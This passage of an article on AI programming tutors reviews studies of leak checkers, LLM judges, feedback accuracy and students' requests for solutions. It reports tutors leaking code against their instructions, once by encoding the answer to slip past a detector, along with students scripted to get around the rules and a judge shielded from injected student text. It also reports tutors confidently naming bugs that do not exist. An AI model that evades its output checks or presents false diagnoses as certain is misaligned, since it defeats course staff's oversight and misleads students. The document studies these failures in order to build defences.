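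Revising a tutor's replies can prevent many leaks, but the effect varies widely. Zhao and colleagues tested a tutor in which a judge checked the replies and a model rewrote them if necessary. With a 72-billion-parameter model as the tutor, this reduced the share of mathematics conversations with a leak from 80% to 8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions, the share fell only from 88% to 61%. Having the tutor reason about how to help before it replied reduced leaks to 8% and 10% in the same two tests, so this cheaper measure is also worth trying.

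### The procedure on three giveaways

The table shows how the procedure handles the three giveaways from the run-length example. It includes every step for comparison, although a real checker could stop earlier.

| Step | Corrected function | Missing line | Fix in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find code | Finds a code block | Finds a line of code | Finds none |
| Parse | Valid function called `rle` | Valid assignment | – |
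| Run tests | All four pass: flagged | Three failing tests now pass: flagged | – |
| Compare | Same as the reference: flagged | 0.80 similar to the added lines: flagged | – |
| Judge | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged, if the judge recognizes the fix |

Only the judge in step 5 can catch a fix described in words, so a course that leaves out that step will miss every such response. The question "What does `count` hold when the loop ends, and what happens to that number?" should pass every step, because it names a variable but contains no code that changes the program and doesn't say what to add. The comma-splitting example should also pass, because its code doesn't make the run-length tests succeed.

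### Measuring the checker

A course team can measure its checker with responses that people have already labelled. Suppose, for example, that a team collects 200 responses and finds 40 giveaways among them. The checker flags 50 responses, and 36 of these are giveaways. *Recall* is the share of giveaways that the checker catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged responses that really are giveaways:

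recall = 36 / 40 = 90%

precision = 36 / 50 = 72%

The checker releases four giveaways, or 2% of the 200 responses. If each request carries this risk independently, a student who makes 20 requests has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing at least one giveaway. In practice, giveaways cluster in certain exercises, so some students will see several and others none.

The checker also flags 14 of the 160 acceptable responses, almost 9%. This over-blocking does little harm if the revised hint is as good as the original. People have to label released responses as well as flagged ones, or the team won't find the four giveaways the checker missed. The checker caught the other 36, but with a sample of only 40 giveaways, its true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

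Precision also depends on the tutor. If a better prompt reduced the giveaways from 40 to 5, the same checker would catch four or five of them but still flag about 17 acceptable responses, so its precision would fall to about 21%. Recall and the share of acceptable responses a checker wrongly flags are therefore better for comparing checkers.

### Pisan's detector, judge and scripted students

The tutor that Pisan described in August 2026 combines a fixed code detector with an LLM judge. The courses use C++, and the detector flags any block of code that is long enough and has typical C++ features, such as braces and semicolons. It also decodes encoded text and checks it for code, because in one logged case the model had encoded the answer. Since the detector follows fixed rules, it makes no exceptions in response to what a student writes.

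By default, the detector allows short snippets and pseudocode with blanks. When the help ceiling forbids code, the detector removes even the opening line of a function or a template with gaps. The tutor's reply appears on the screen as the model writes it, so the detector holds back each code block until it is complete, then releases or replaces it.

The judge is a small model that checks only risky replies, such as those about code when the ceiling forbids code. It receives the draft, the rules for that reply and any course material the tutor has retrieved, but not the student's message, which could contain text meant to influence it. The judge can allow the draft, return it for revision or block it, and must give a one-sentence reason. The tutor revises a returned draft once. If the detector still finds code, the student gets a standard message instead. Pisan prefers revision to refusal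 because students who meet too many refusals may go back to an unguarded chatbot.

Pisan tested the system with messages written for four kinds of simulated student. One honestly wanted help, one kept demanding the code, and two tried to get around the rules. A stronger model reviewed the tutor's replies. The targets were for at least 95% of replies to stay within the help ceiling and for the judge to require revisions after no more than 5% of honest requests.

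| Run | Replies within the ceiling | Honest requests with a revision | Main changes before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 77% | 43% | – |
| 2 | 96% | 43% | Stricter detector; higher ceiling for students who show faulty code |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | No invented sources; higher ceiling for every message involving code |
| Final | 100% | 0% | No naming of the bug or fix; no source needed for general programming facts |

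The first run seemed even worse, with only 54% of replies rated within the ceiling, but about half of the apparent violations were reviewing errors. The reviewing model hadn't received the course material the tutor was citing, so it treated legitimate references as unsupported.

At first, Pisan's tutor gave partial code when pressed, such as the opening line of a function or a template with blanks. The stricter detector fixed that, but the judge still revised many replies to honest students, and the cause was unclear until Pisan began recording the judge's reasons. Two-thirds of the remaining cases involved invented sources. The tutor's instructions required it to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, so it made up a source when it had found nothing relevant. Most of the other replies exceeded a limit on code that was set too low for debugging.

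Later runs exposed replies that named the exact bug in words. The last problem was in the judge, which required a source for an ordinary fact about C++. Recording reasons was probably the most useful part of the method. Without them, the 43% figure could have led a designer to loosen the judge, when the ceiling and the instructions were at fault.

The final scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each run had only about two dozen exchanges, and even if all 24 replies in a run comply, the true violation rate could be as high as 12%. The runs also reused scripted messages, so the fixes may work less well on new ones. No real students took part, and language models judged the replies. The detector is known to miss code split across several blocks, solutions in plain words and solutions in another programming language, so the system depends on the judge to catch these.

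### The cost of strict checking

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* warns about reusing test cases. It describes a mathematics tutor that puts every reply through a single checkpoint. Fixed rules look for the answer, decisive operations and numbers that give too much away, and a second model can also check the whole conversation. If a reply fails, the student gets a prepared message that fits the kind of help the tutor had chosen.

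The fixed rules at first caught 40% of the leaks in a set of 200 cases. After revision, they caught all of them with no false alarms. On 200 new cases with encoded answers, the revised rules caught no leaks, while the second model caught 83% and wrongly flagged 4% of the acceptable replies. A team should therefore set aside some labelled responses and use them only for the final measurement.

The system's main experiment compared different checks on the same 599 replies from Google's Gemini 3.5. Without a check, at least two of three LLM judges flagged 181 replies as leaks. With the strictest check, none were flagged, but the system had replaced 581 of the 599 replies with prepared messages, and the average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A simple program that always produced a prompt about the next subgoal also had no flagged replies and scored slightly higher,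 at 1.37, so there is little reason to use the model if a check replaces nearly everything it writes.

A second experiment used 40 new problems and 480 conversations in which a simulated student tried to get the answer. Checking reduced the number of flagged conversations from 42 to 8. Seven of the eight contained a leak before the check, and a prepared message introduced the leak in the eighth. The system replaced 336 of 800 replies, and helpfulness fell again, though by less than in the first experiment.

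Three human raters examined a sample of replies from the second experiment. The panel had flagged only about a tenth of the replies that most raters considered leaks, so replies can still give away the solution even when LLM judges flag none of them. Checking was still useful, since it cut leaks by about half according to the raters' majority verdict, from 32 of 117 replies to 16 of 119.

*EduGuard* applies more of its controls before writing a reply. The system first decides whether a request calls for an explanation, a hint, help locating a bug, correction of a misconception or a refusal with guidance. It then writes a reply from course material and checks it for solutions and unsupported claims. If the reply fails, the system tries once more. If that also fails, it declines to give the answer but offers guidance.

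On a test set of 600 questions, *EduGuard* gave away answers in 9.8% of the cases where the rules allowed only limited help. The six comparison systems did so in 17.8% to 31.2% of those cases. The worst of them used course material but had no rules about how much to reveal, and in one example it assembled nearly complete code from the instructions for a lab exercise.

Removing the step that chooses the kind of help raised *EduGuard*'s leak rate to 27.0%, while removing the check for unsupported claims raised it only to 13.2%. This suggests that a check after the reply can't make up for choosing the wrong kind of help beforehand.

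Stricter checking also made *EduGuard* refuse or rewrite more acceptable replies. The system normally rejects a reply if more than 20% of its claims lack support in the course material, and at this limit it refused or rewrote 9.7% of acceptable replies. The figure was 18.6% at a limit of 10% and 5.4% at a limit of 30%. These results come from questions that instructors and assistants wrote for the test, and the leak measure relied partly on the same kind of course rules that the system was built to follow. On 150 questions from a public course forum, the leak rate was similar, at 8.9%.

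### Testing an explanation on a simulated student

None of these checks measures whether a response that withholds the solution is useful. Phung and colleagues tested usefulness by giving the feedback to a weaker language model that played the student. GPT-4 received a failing test and, where possible, a repaired program, and wrote a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tried to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it.

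If *n*₁ is the number of successful repairs without the explanation and *n*₂ the number with it, the system accepted the hint only when both of these conditions held:

- *n*₂ ≥ *n*₁
- *n*₂ ≥ 5, or *n*₂ was at least three higher than *n*₁

The first condition rejects explanations that make the task harder. The second rejects those that leave the simulated student failing most of the time, unless they clearly help. In one case, successes rose from two to six, and the system accepted the hint. In another, successes fell from eight to none because the explanation blamed the wrong part of the program. The system started over after each rejection and gave no hint if all three attempts failed.

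Two human experts rated the hints for 79 faulty programs. A good hint had to be correct, informative and easy to understand, without giving too much detail.

| | Basic algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hints without the check | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Good hints with the check | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Programs that received a hint with the check | 76.0% | 87.5% | 73.3% |
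| Good hints from human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The check made the hints more reliable by withholding them for between an eighth and a quarter of the programs. The human tutors wrote a hint for every program, so their figures include the difficult cases that the system could skip. The largest improvement was in basic algorithms, which had only 25 programs.

A stronger simulated student made the check worse. With GPT-4 as the student, the share of good hints in basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 84.8%, because GPT-4 often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong. This is a bigger problem now because most current models would probably repair the run-length program every time without help. The check therefore needs a weak model or harder programs to show whether the explanation makes a difference.

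The attempts without the explanation are essential because models often improve just by trying again, as Cupiał and colleagues found. On programming contest problems, average success rose by 17.8 percentage points over ten attempts without feedback and by 35.1 points with feedback from the best available teacher model. About half of the improvement with feedback might therefore have happened without it. The results also depended more on which model played the student than on which one gave the feedback, so success with one simulated student may not carry over to another, let alone to a person.

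The check can show that an explanation contains correct information that helps someone repair the program, but not that a beginner would understand the hint or learn from it. Phung and colleagues ran the check on the detailed explanation instead of the hint that the student would see. The check worked less well when they used the hint itself, partly because a short hint gives the simulated student less to act on.

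The check also doesn't detect giveaways. If the explanation for the run-length program included the corrected function, the simulated student could copy it and succeed ten times out of ten. The hint "`count` should start at 0" would probably fail, because following it breaks the program further. But "After the loop, add the last character and its count" would probably pass easily, so the tutor still has to check separately whether the hint gives the solution away.

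## Checking that the feedback is true

A hint that withholds the solution can still be false. Language models sometimes report problems that don't exist, miss real ones, or find the right place in the code but explain the problem wrongly. Software can catch some of these mistakes by running the student's program, and newer models make fewer of them, but students often don't notice the ones that remain.

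### What a false clue costs

A student who gets no hint about the run-length program still has a program with one fault. If a tutor tells the student that `count` should start at 0, and the student makes the change, the program has two. The new fault does most of its damage later, when the student finds the real one and adds the guarded line after the loop:

| Input | Expected | Line added | Line added, but `count` starts at 0 |
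|---|---|---|---|
| `AAABB` | `A3B2` | `A3B2` | `A2B2` |
| `ABC` | `A1B1C1` | `A1B1C1` | `A0B1C1` |
| `AAAA` | `A4` | `A4` | `A3` |

The added line alone makes all three tests pass. If the student also follows the false advice, the tests all still fail, so the student may well decide that the new line was a mistake and delete it.

Hellas and colleagues warn that students can spend their time fixing non-existent issues and miss the real ones. The feedback's confident tone makes this more likely. Fewer than ten of the 150 GPT-3.5 responses they studied expressed any doubt, and many of the confident ones were wrong.

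Some false statements are easier for students to dismiss than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In a question about who owned dogs or cats, the model's feedback mentioned birds and fish, which might puzzle a student for a few minutes. Eight other responses confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. The researchers expect mistakes about concepts to do more lasting harm, although they didn't measure this. The advice about `count` is also a conceptual mistake, because a beginner could take it as a general rule about counters.

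### Comparing the model's verdict with the tests

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose an automatic check that needs no second model. It compares the yes-or-no verdict in their response template with the unit test results. If the two disagree, the tutor doesn't show the response.

| | Model's verdict: correct | Model's verdict: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes the tests | True positive: nothing to fix | False negative: stop the response |
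| Program fails the tests | False positive: stop the response | True negative: the response can go ahead |

In this table, "positive" means *correct*. Other researchers often use the word the opposite way, so that a "false positive" is a reported issue that doesn't exist. Here, non-existent issues are certain to appear in the false negatives, where the model looks for faults in a program that works.

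Three measures summarize the table, with TP, FN, FP and TN standing for the numbers of programs in the four cells:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all programs

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Accuracy is the share of all programs that the model judges correctly. Sensitivity is the share of correct programs it recognizes as correct, and specificity is the share of faulty programs it recognizes as faulty. Specificity matters more for a debugging tutor, since students mostly ask for help with programs that fail. But a model could reach 100% specificity by calling every program faulty. GPT-4 Turbo came close to this on an exercise about rearranging a list, where it recognized all 45 faulty programs but also called 35 of the 47 correct ones faulty.

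### The check on 118 student programs

The first exercise in the Barcelona study asks for a function that decides whether any rotation of a string is a palindrome. A rotation moves the last character to the front, so `AAB` passes because it becomes `ABA`. Of the 118 submissions, 59 passed the tests and 59 failed. The published percentages for GPT-4 Turbo correspond to these counts:

| | Verdict: correct | Verdict: incorrect |
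|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 45 | 14 |
| Fails the tests | 2 | 57 |

accuracy = (45 + 57) / 118 = 86.4%

sensitivity = 45 / 59 = 76.3%

specificity = 57 / 59 = 96.6%

The check would have stopped 16 responses. Two of these were for faulty programs in which the model had found nothing to fix, so at least two of the 59 responses on faulty programs (3.4%) were wrong. Researchers can get this figure without reading any responses. When they read the responses, they found that seven of the 59 (11.8%) named no real issue, and that the check had caught only two of those seven.

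Even 11.8% leaves out responses that name a real issue and a non-existent one together. In 52.5% of the 59 responses, the model mentioned something that had no bearing on the tests. Sometimes this was only a matter of style, but 61.3% of these responses named a non-existent issue:

59 × 0.525 × 0.613 ≈ 19

About 19 of the 59 responses, almost a third, described a fault that wasn't there. Only five of the 57 responses with an "incorrect" verdict failed to identify a real issue, so at least 14 of the 19 described a real fault as well as a false one. A student who follows such a response fixes one line but may break another.

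The same calculation for all five exercises shows how little the automatic figure reveals about non-existent issues:

| Exercise | Faulty programs | No real issue named: automatic minimum | No real issue named: manual reading | Non-existent issue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 59 | 3.4% | 11.8% | about 32% |
| Run-length encoding | 60 | 8.3% | 11.7% | about 20% |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 40 | 30.0% | 32.5% | about 37% |
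| Rearranging a list around a value | 45 | 0.0% | 4.4% | about 33% |
| Finding pairs with a given sum | 34 | 5.9% | 5.9% | about 42% |

The automatic figure is only a lower bound on the share of feedback that is false, because the check compares only the verdicts. "Incorrect, because `count` should start at 0" passes the check because its verdict on the run-length program is right, even though its reason is wrong. The bound is still useful for rejecting a model early. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the palindrome exercise, it was 57.6%, which was reason enough not to use that model.

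The check also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a student has added the missing line without its guard, and the course has no test for the empty string. A model that warns about a crash on empty input is right, but its verdict disagrees with the tests, so the check blocks its response. Course staff should review these disagreements occasionally, because some will be caused by a missing test.

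### Correct repairs with wrong explanations

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations were better when its repairs passed the tests, since a model that can repair a program has presumably understood what was wrong with it. The explanations were no better in the two exercises, out of five, where enough repairs failed to allow a comparison. On the palindrome exercise, 72.7% of the responses with a working repair named a real issue, compared with 75.0% of those with a failed repair. On run-length encoding, the figures were 60.9% and 71.4%.

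GPT-4 Turbo's results are consistent with this. Its repairs on the palindrome exercise passed the tests 97.0% of the time, but about a third of its responses on the faulty programs described a problem that didn't exist. This may be because a model can write a standard solution without identifying which of the student's lines was wrong. That would also explain why its repairs differed so much from the students' programs.

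### Whether students notice

False feedback would matter less if students could recognize it. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez gave 11 first-year students up to four programs, each with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo, and asked whether the feedback identified real errors. Students who thought it did also rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Program | Feedback | Students who accepted it | Average usefulness |
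|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes, faulty | True | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| Palindromes, faulty | False | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Run-length, faulty | True, but incomplete | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Run-length, correct | False | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

On the run-length exercise, students accepted the false feedback slightly more often than the true feedback and found it more useful. Only 9 of their 20 judgements were right, about what guessing would give. These numbers are very small, but the students were probably more alert than someone working alone before a deadline, because the researchers had told them that the programs might contain errors.

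Many of the students who judged correctly had made the suggested change and run the program. Others went by how the feedback sounded, and some thought a false response was "perfect". The cross-check would have stopped the false run-length feedback, because that program passed its tests. It would probably have missed the false palindrome feedback, because that program was faulty and only the feedback's reasons were wrong.

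Larger studies in real courses also suggest that students' ratings are a poor way to find false feedback. In *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (2025), Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues ran an experiment with 185 students in a programming lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. Experts found false statements in AI feedback that had satisfied the students. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025) describes 11 hints that students rated helpful and experts rated low in quality, mostly because they were partly incorrect. Those students may have used the correct parts to fix their programs, so a partly false hint can still help someone, but the ratings won't show that it was partly false.

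Warnings have a limited effect. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) studied 23 children aged 9 to 13 who worked on Scratch exercises with a voice tutor. The children first watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. Afterwards, 39.1% still trusted its answers to be correct every time.

### Accuracy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Hellas and colleagues found that 72 of GPT-3.5's 150 responses (48%) included issues that did not exist. The rate varied widely by exercise. It was nine out of ten for a program that subtracts two numbers and one out of ten for a program that prints a name. In one response, the model correctly identified that a loop started one position too late, but then advised the student to delete an "extra" closing brace, which would have caused a syntax error because the program needed it.

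Rates for later models are mostly lower, but they count different things:

| Model | Setting | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Help requests, Aalto | Response names a non-existent issue | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Faulty exam programs, Barcelona | Response names a non-existent issue | about 20–42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Live lab, Kanpur | Hallucination (wrong and misleading feedback) | 8.7% |
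| GPT-4o mini | Python course, United States | Hint is incorrect, according to an LLM judge | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, by voice | Scratch lessons, Germany | Spoken turn names a non-existent error | 4.1% |

The two rows for GPT-4 Turbo show how much the circumstances matter. The prompt in Kanpur included the test results, which showed what had gone wrong, while the prompt in Barcelona included the tests but not their results. The definition in Kanpur was also narrower. By the researchers' count, the model there was about as accurate as the human assistants, with a precision of 0.87 against 0.88, although the assistants had handled only 17 requests without AI. One of the assistants' replies was also false and misleading.

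The 2.0% error rate comes from the classroom study by Heickal and Lan, in which GPT-4.1 judged 442 written hints and rated 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague, 2.0% incorrect and none harmful. Each hint was brief and covered one issue, which leaves less room for error than a full list of faults, as Pădurean and colleagues' results also suggest. But no person checked the 442 verdicts, and LLM judges have tended to be lenient about whether an issue exists, so the true error rate may be higher.

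The Scratch tutor's low rate of naming non-existent errors is misleading, because it made other mistakes more often. It named a non-existent error in 48 of 1,170 turns, or about twice per child in a 45-minute session. It gave incorrect instructions in 231 turns, or about ten per child. It also missed the mistake in 61.5% of the 603 turns where there was one to discuss, and sometimes praised misplaced blocks. It had to read each program from an image of the child's screen, and nothing checked its statements against what the program did.

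Before the lessons, one of the researchers tested the tutor alone in a quiet room, using typical mistakes and describing each one neutrally. The tutor missed only 15.7% of them. In the lessons, the children usually answered in a few words, often just "yes", which gave the model much less information. The model version also changed between the trial and the lessons, so the comparison isn't exact, but a team that tests a tutor only with its own careful questions will probably overestimate its accuracy.

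Models that reason through a problem before answering are better at finding faults. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on novices' programs, including some from a university's internal network that could not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate, and the wording of the prompt hardly affected them, whereas GPT-4 needed carefully designed prompts. Accuracy still fell on harder problems, and some models gave long explanations that made the fault hard to find.

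Models still have trouble recognizing correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short tasks, without any tests. The models often rejected the correct solutions, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, as feedback prompts usually do. A tutor shouldn't ask the model for a list of issues when a program passes its tests.

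Course content can also be too new for a model. Mihaylova and colleagues found that GPT-4o's hints were worse in the part of a web development course that covered technologies released after the model's training. In 12 of the messages students rated as poor, GPT-4o reported errors that weren't there. In 7, it found no issue in a program that was failing its tests, a mistake the cross-check would catch.

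For written hints on ordinary beginners' exercises, false feedback has fallen from about half of responses to perhaps a tenth or less, provided the model sees the test results and comments on only one issue. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of those tested and probably make fewer mistakes. But even if only 2% of hints were false, 200 students who each asked for ten would receive about 40 false ones in total.

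### Test cases written by a model

A tutor can also respond with a new test case that the student's program fails. The only claim in such a response is that a certain input should produce a certain output, and software can check that completely. Heickal and Lan ran test cases that GPT-4o mini had written for students against both the student's program and a reference solution. Only 66% were valid, meaning that the student's program failed and the reference solution passed. The reference solution failed another 24%, and the remaining 10% exposed no fault in the student's program.

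For the run-length exercise, the three outcomes could look like this:

| Test case | Student's program | Reference solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rle("AAAA") == "A4"` | Fails | Passes | Valid |
| `rle("ABC") == "ABC"` | Fails | Fails | The expected output is wrong |
| `rle("") == ""` | Passes | Passes | No fault exposed |

A wrong expected output is the dangerous kind of error. A student who trusts `rle("ABC") == "ABC"` will try to leave out counts of 1, even though the exercise requires them, and a correct program would fail the test. Students who received invalid test cases had lower pass rates, but this may be partly because models write worse tests for badly broken programs.

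The same model, in the same course, gave a wrong expected output in about a quarter of its test cases but an incorrect hint only 2% of the time. Some of the gap exists because working out an exact output is harder than describing a fault. The gap is still suspicious, because Heickal and Lan ran the test cases to check them but asked another model to check the hints, and the second method can miss errors that the first would catch.

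They suggest training models to predict which test cases are invalid. A course that has a reference solution can instead run both programs and discard any test case that the reference solution fails or the student's program passes. Better still, the model can propose only the input, and the reference solution can supply the expected output. That output is right as long as the reference solution is, and the software only has to request another input when the student's program gives the same result.

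### Running code, withholding feedback and human review

The easiest improvement is to run the student's program before the model comments on it. In the data science course that Phung and colleagues describe, the system runs the code, has the model write a corrected program, and then asks the model for a hint about one bug, giving it both the faulty output and the correction. For the run-length program, the prompt could include the facts that `AAABB` returns `A3` and that `count` is 2 when the loop ends. The model then doesn't have to work out these facts, and software can check any statement in the hint about what the function returns.

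Models can still give false feedback when they have the failing tests and the correct solution. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Feedback for Debugging Assistance in CS1* (2026) gave models both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback was so misleading that the study dropped the model, and the GPT-4 models still sometimes added non-existent bugs to the real ones.

Running the advice can catch some of the remaining errors. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the model's fix against the tests. A working fix doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, so a tutor should test the change that the explanation calls for. A separate model call can turn the diagnosis into an edit, with an instruction to change nothing else. Setting `count` to 0 at the start leaves every failing test failing, so the tutor would discard that diagnosis. A program with two faults needs more care, because repairing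 only one may not make any test pass.

When a response fails a check, the tutor can generate another or withhold the comment. A safe replacement is a statement taken directly from running the program, such as "For `AAABB`, your function returns `A3`." This is less helpful than a good hint, but it's true. Withholding does little harm if the check rarely rejects true responses, so a course team should count how many it rejects.

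Wang used a weaker condition for withholding. His system checked whether the code quoted in a message appeared in the student's submission, and sent messages with unverifiable quotations to quality control. It never ran the students' programs. The check catches a comment on a line that doesn't exist, but not a false comment on a real line such as `count = 1`. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez suggest training a predictor on responses that people have already marked as right or wrong, as developers do to estimate the quality of machine translations, but they had not yet built one.

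Human reviewers often miss errors in AI feedback. For the harder exercise in Kanpur, some teaching assistants received AI drafts that they could approve, edit or delete. About 9% of the drafts contained hallucinations, but the assistants never deleted any of the AI's text, and only one edited it. They did add their own comments to about 83% of the responses. Assistants whose drafts were written as guiding questions also took longer than those without AI.

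Students can ask a human for help when an AI hint fails, as they could in Phung and colleagues' course. They rated 146 of 673 hints unhelpful but asked the instructor about only 16, and a student who believes a false hint has no reason to ask. When the AI hint was incorrect, six of the instructor's seven replies were also of low quality, perhaps because the same programs were hard for people to diagnose.

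People can still write excellent feedback. In the study that dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo, feedback from two experienced assistants improved students' ability to identify bugs 2.5 times as much as the best AI feedback did. But approving a fluent draft is different from writing feedback, and it's easy to do without checking anything. A reviewer who had to make the suggested change and run the tests before approving a draft would soon see that starting `count` at 0 doesn't fix the program.

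## When students ask for the answer

A tutor that withholds solutions helps only the students who keep using it, and students can easily switch to a chatbot that doesn't. In courses that have used such tutors, most students reportedly like them, but some still ask for the code and many also use ordinary chatbots. Designers therefore have to plan how the tutor will respond when a student asks for the answer.

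### What deployed tutors recorded

CodeAid was an AI tutor designed never to show solution code. Instead, it explained concepts, suggested fixes in words and wrote pseudocode. Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) report in *CodeAid* that 372 students in a second-year C programming course of about 700 at the University of Toronto sent it 8,132 questions over 12 weeks. In a sample of 1,749 responses, 37 (2%) contained one to three lines of solution code. The pseudocode gave away more. When students asked for help writing code, 53% of the sampled responses set out exactly the behavior they had requested, which can amount to a solution in words.

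Students asked directly for code in about a tenth of their questions. Many wanted fuller answers with example code, while others wanted "a hint rather than the answer". Students rated the feature for fixing code lowest, at 2.67 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for general questions. Only 63% of the sampled responses about fixing code were correct, so the low rating reflects errors as well as withheld solutions. Hints are also harder to check because students have to write code to test them, whereas they can run ChatGPT's code immediately.

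The course allowed CodeAid and banned ChatGPT. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 38% of the 200 respondents said they had used both, 19% only ChatGPT and 23% only CodeAid, so more than half had broken the rule. Students used ChatGPT to get solutions, but also because they found it easier to use and liked that it accepted longer inputs.

Harvard's introductory course, CS50, has a similar rule. It treats using ChatGPT and similar tools as academically dishonest unless a course explicitly allows it, but permits its own chatbot, the "duck". (Programmers sometimes find a bug by explaining their code to a rubber duck.) *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 500 on-campus students at the end of autumn 2023. Of the 73% who had answered, 86% liked or loved the course's AI tools. The survey was not anonymous, which may have made the answers more favourable.

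The duck may also have been popular because it gave away more than the course intended. Its instructions forbade direct code solutions. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10 million messages and found blocks of code in 22% of the duck's responses and 48% of conversations. Some of these blocks were probably harmless, but what the duck called a basic example often answered the student's question in full. The share of responses with code rose from 20% to 25% when the course moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

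Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, gave 39 business students in Linz a Python tutor that could see the exercise, the student's code and the course materials. Of 304 messages the researchers classified, 61 asked for an explanation of a concept and 47 asked the tutor to write the solution. Students agreed that the tutor gave hints instead of complete solutions (4.18 out of 5). They were less sure they could get from the hints to a solution (3.36), and only slightly preferred it to ChatGPT for learning (3.38).

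### Who chooses to see the solution

The most direct evidence comes from a tutor that let students switch off its limits. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 students in one lab of an introductory C course at a university in Australasia. The lab had one code-writing task and two debugging tasks. Students could chat with a guarded tutor and, once they had started, press a "See Solution" button for an unrestricted answer. The instructors told them they were welcome to use it.

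Half the students never pressed the button, and 14% pressed it for all three tasks. They used it least (17%) for a faulty function that was meant to find repeated values, compared with 38% and 39% for the other two tasks. CodeHelp once gave away the fix for the same fault by describing it in words. The guarded tutor may have done so too, which would have left students little reason to press the button.

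Students who viewed all three solutions averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, while those who viewed two, one or none averaged 72 or 73. So occasional use isn't a concern. The lower average doesn't show that the solutions did harm, because weaker students probably needed them more.

Many students blamed the deadline, but the logs only partly support this explanation. About half of the students who started midweek or on the last day used the button, but only 35% of those who started on the first day did. Weaker students made more of their requests at the last minute because they started later. In the lowest quarter of the class, 52% of requests came on the final day, compared with 8% in the top quarter.

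Students most often said they had used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others said they were short of time, curious about a different solution, or lazy. Those who avoided it mostly wanted to solve the problem themselves or found the chat sufficient. Some felt that pressing it was cheating, although the course allowed it. One limitation is that the guarded tutor did not receive the exercise description, so poor hints may have led some students to ask for the solution.

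School pupils show a similar pattern. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2025) studied two Dutch classes that used a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions. In one class of 18, pupils who devoted a larger share of their messages to getting solutions had much lower midterm grades (a rank correlation of −0.85). In the other class, of 19, the correlation was only −0.26 and could easily be due to chance. A request for the answer can be a sign that a pupil is already behind, which is a reason to offer better help instead of just refusing.

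### Ways to respond

The simplest response is to refuse kindly and offer a next step. *Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) tested this with a scripted beginner who wrote that a loop was crashing at the end and added, "Fix the code for me." An ordinary assistant returned the corrected loop. The paper's tutor declined and asked the beginner to trace the loop variable to its final value and compare it with the valid positions in the array. No students took part, so the test shows only that a tutor can respond this way. A next step gives the student something to do right away, but another question may not help a student who asked for the answer because the last question didn't help.

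The tutor can then give more explicit help if the student has made a real attempt. This gives students an honest way to get more help and shows them that effort is rewarded. Several of the eight programming teachers Kazemitabaar and colleagues interviewed suggested showing the code after repeated failures. One disagreed, arguing that if human assistants may not show solutions, the software shouldn't either.

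A worked solution to a different problem gives the student a complete example to study without giving them code they can paste in. Hou and colleagues tell their tutor to give a small example of this kind instead of asking another similar question, which "reads as stalling". The example has to differ enough from the exercise that students can't easily adapt it, since some of the duck's examples needed only minor changes to become a full solution.

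Another option is to show the solution and then ask the student about it. One of the interviewed teachers proposed locking the tutor after it shows code until the student has done something useful, such as explaining the answer. This suits students who want to check their work, as many of Kapoor and colleagues' students did, and lets stuck students continue. A student can have another chatbot write the explanation, so the tutor should also ask for a small change to the program, which at least requires the student to run it.

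CS50 limits requests by giving each student ten "hearts". Each message uses one, and a heart returns every three minutes. A student can therefore send ten messages in quick succession but only about 20 an hour after that. Liu and colleagues wanted to control costs, then about $0.05 per message, and to make students think before asking. Some students wanted a looser limit. The limit most restricts the students who need the most help, and they can use ChatGPT while they wait. Limiting only requests for solutions would largely avoid these problems.

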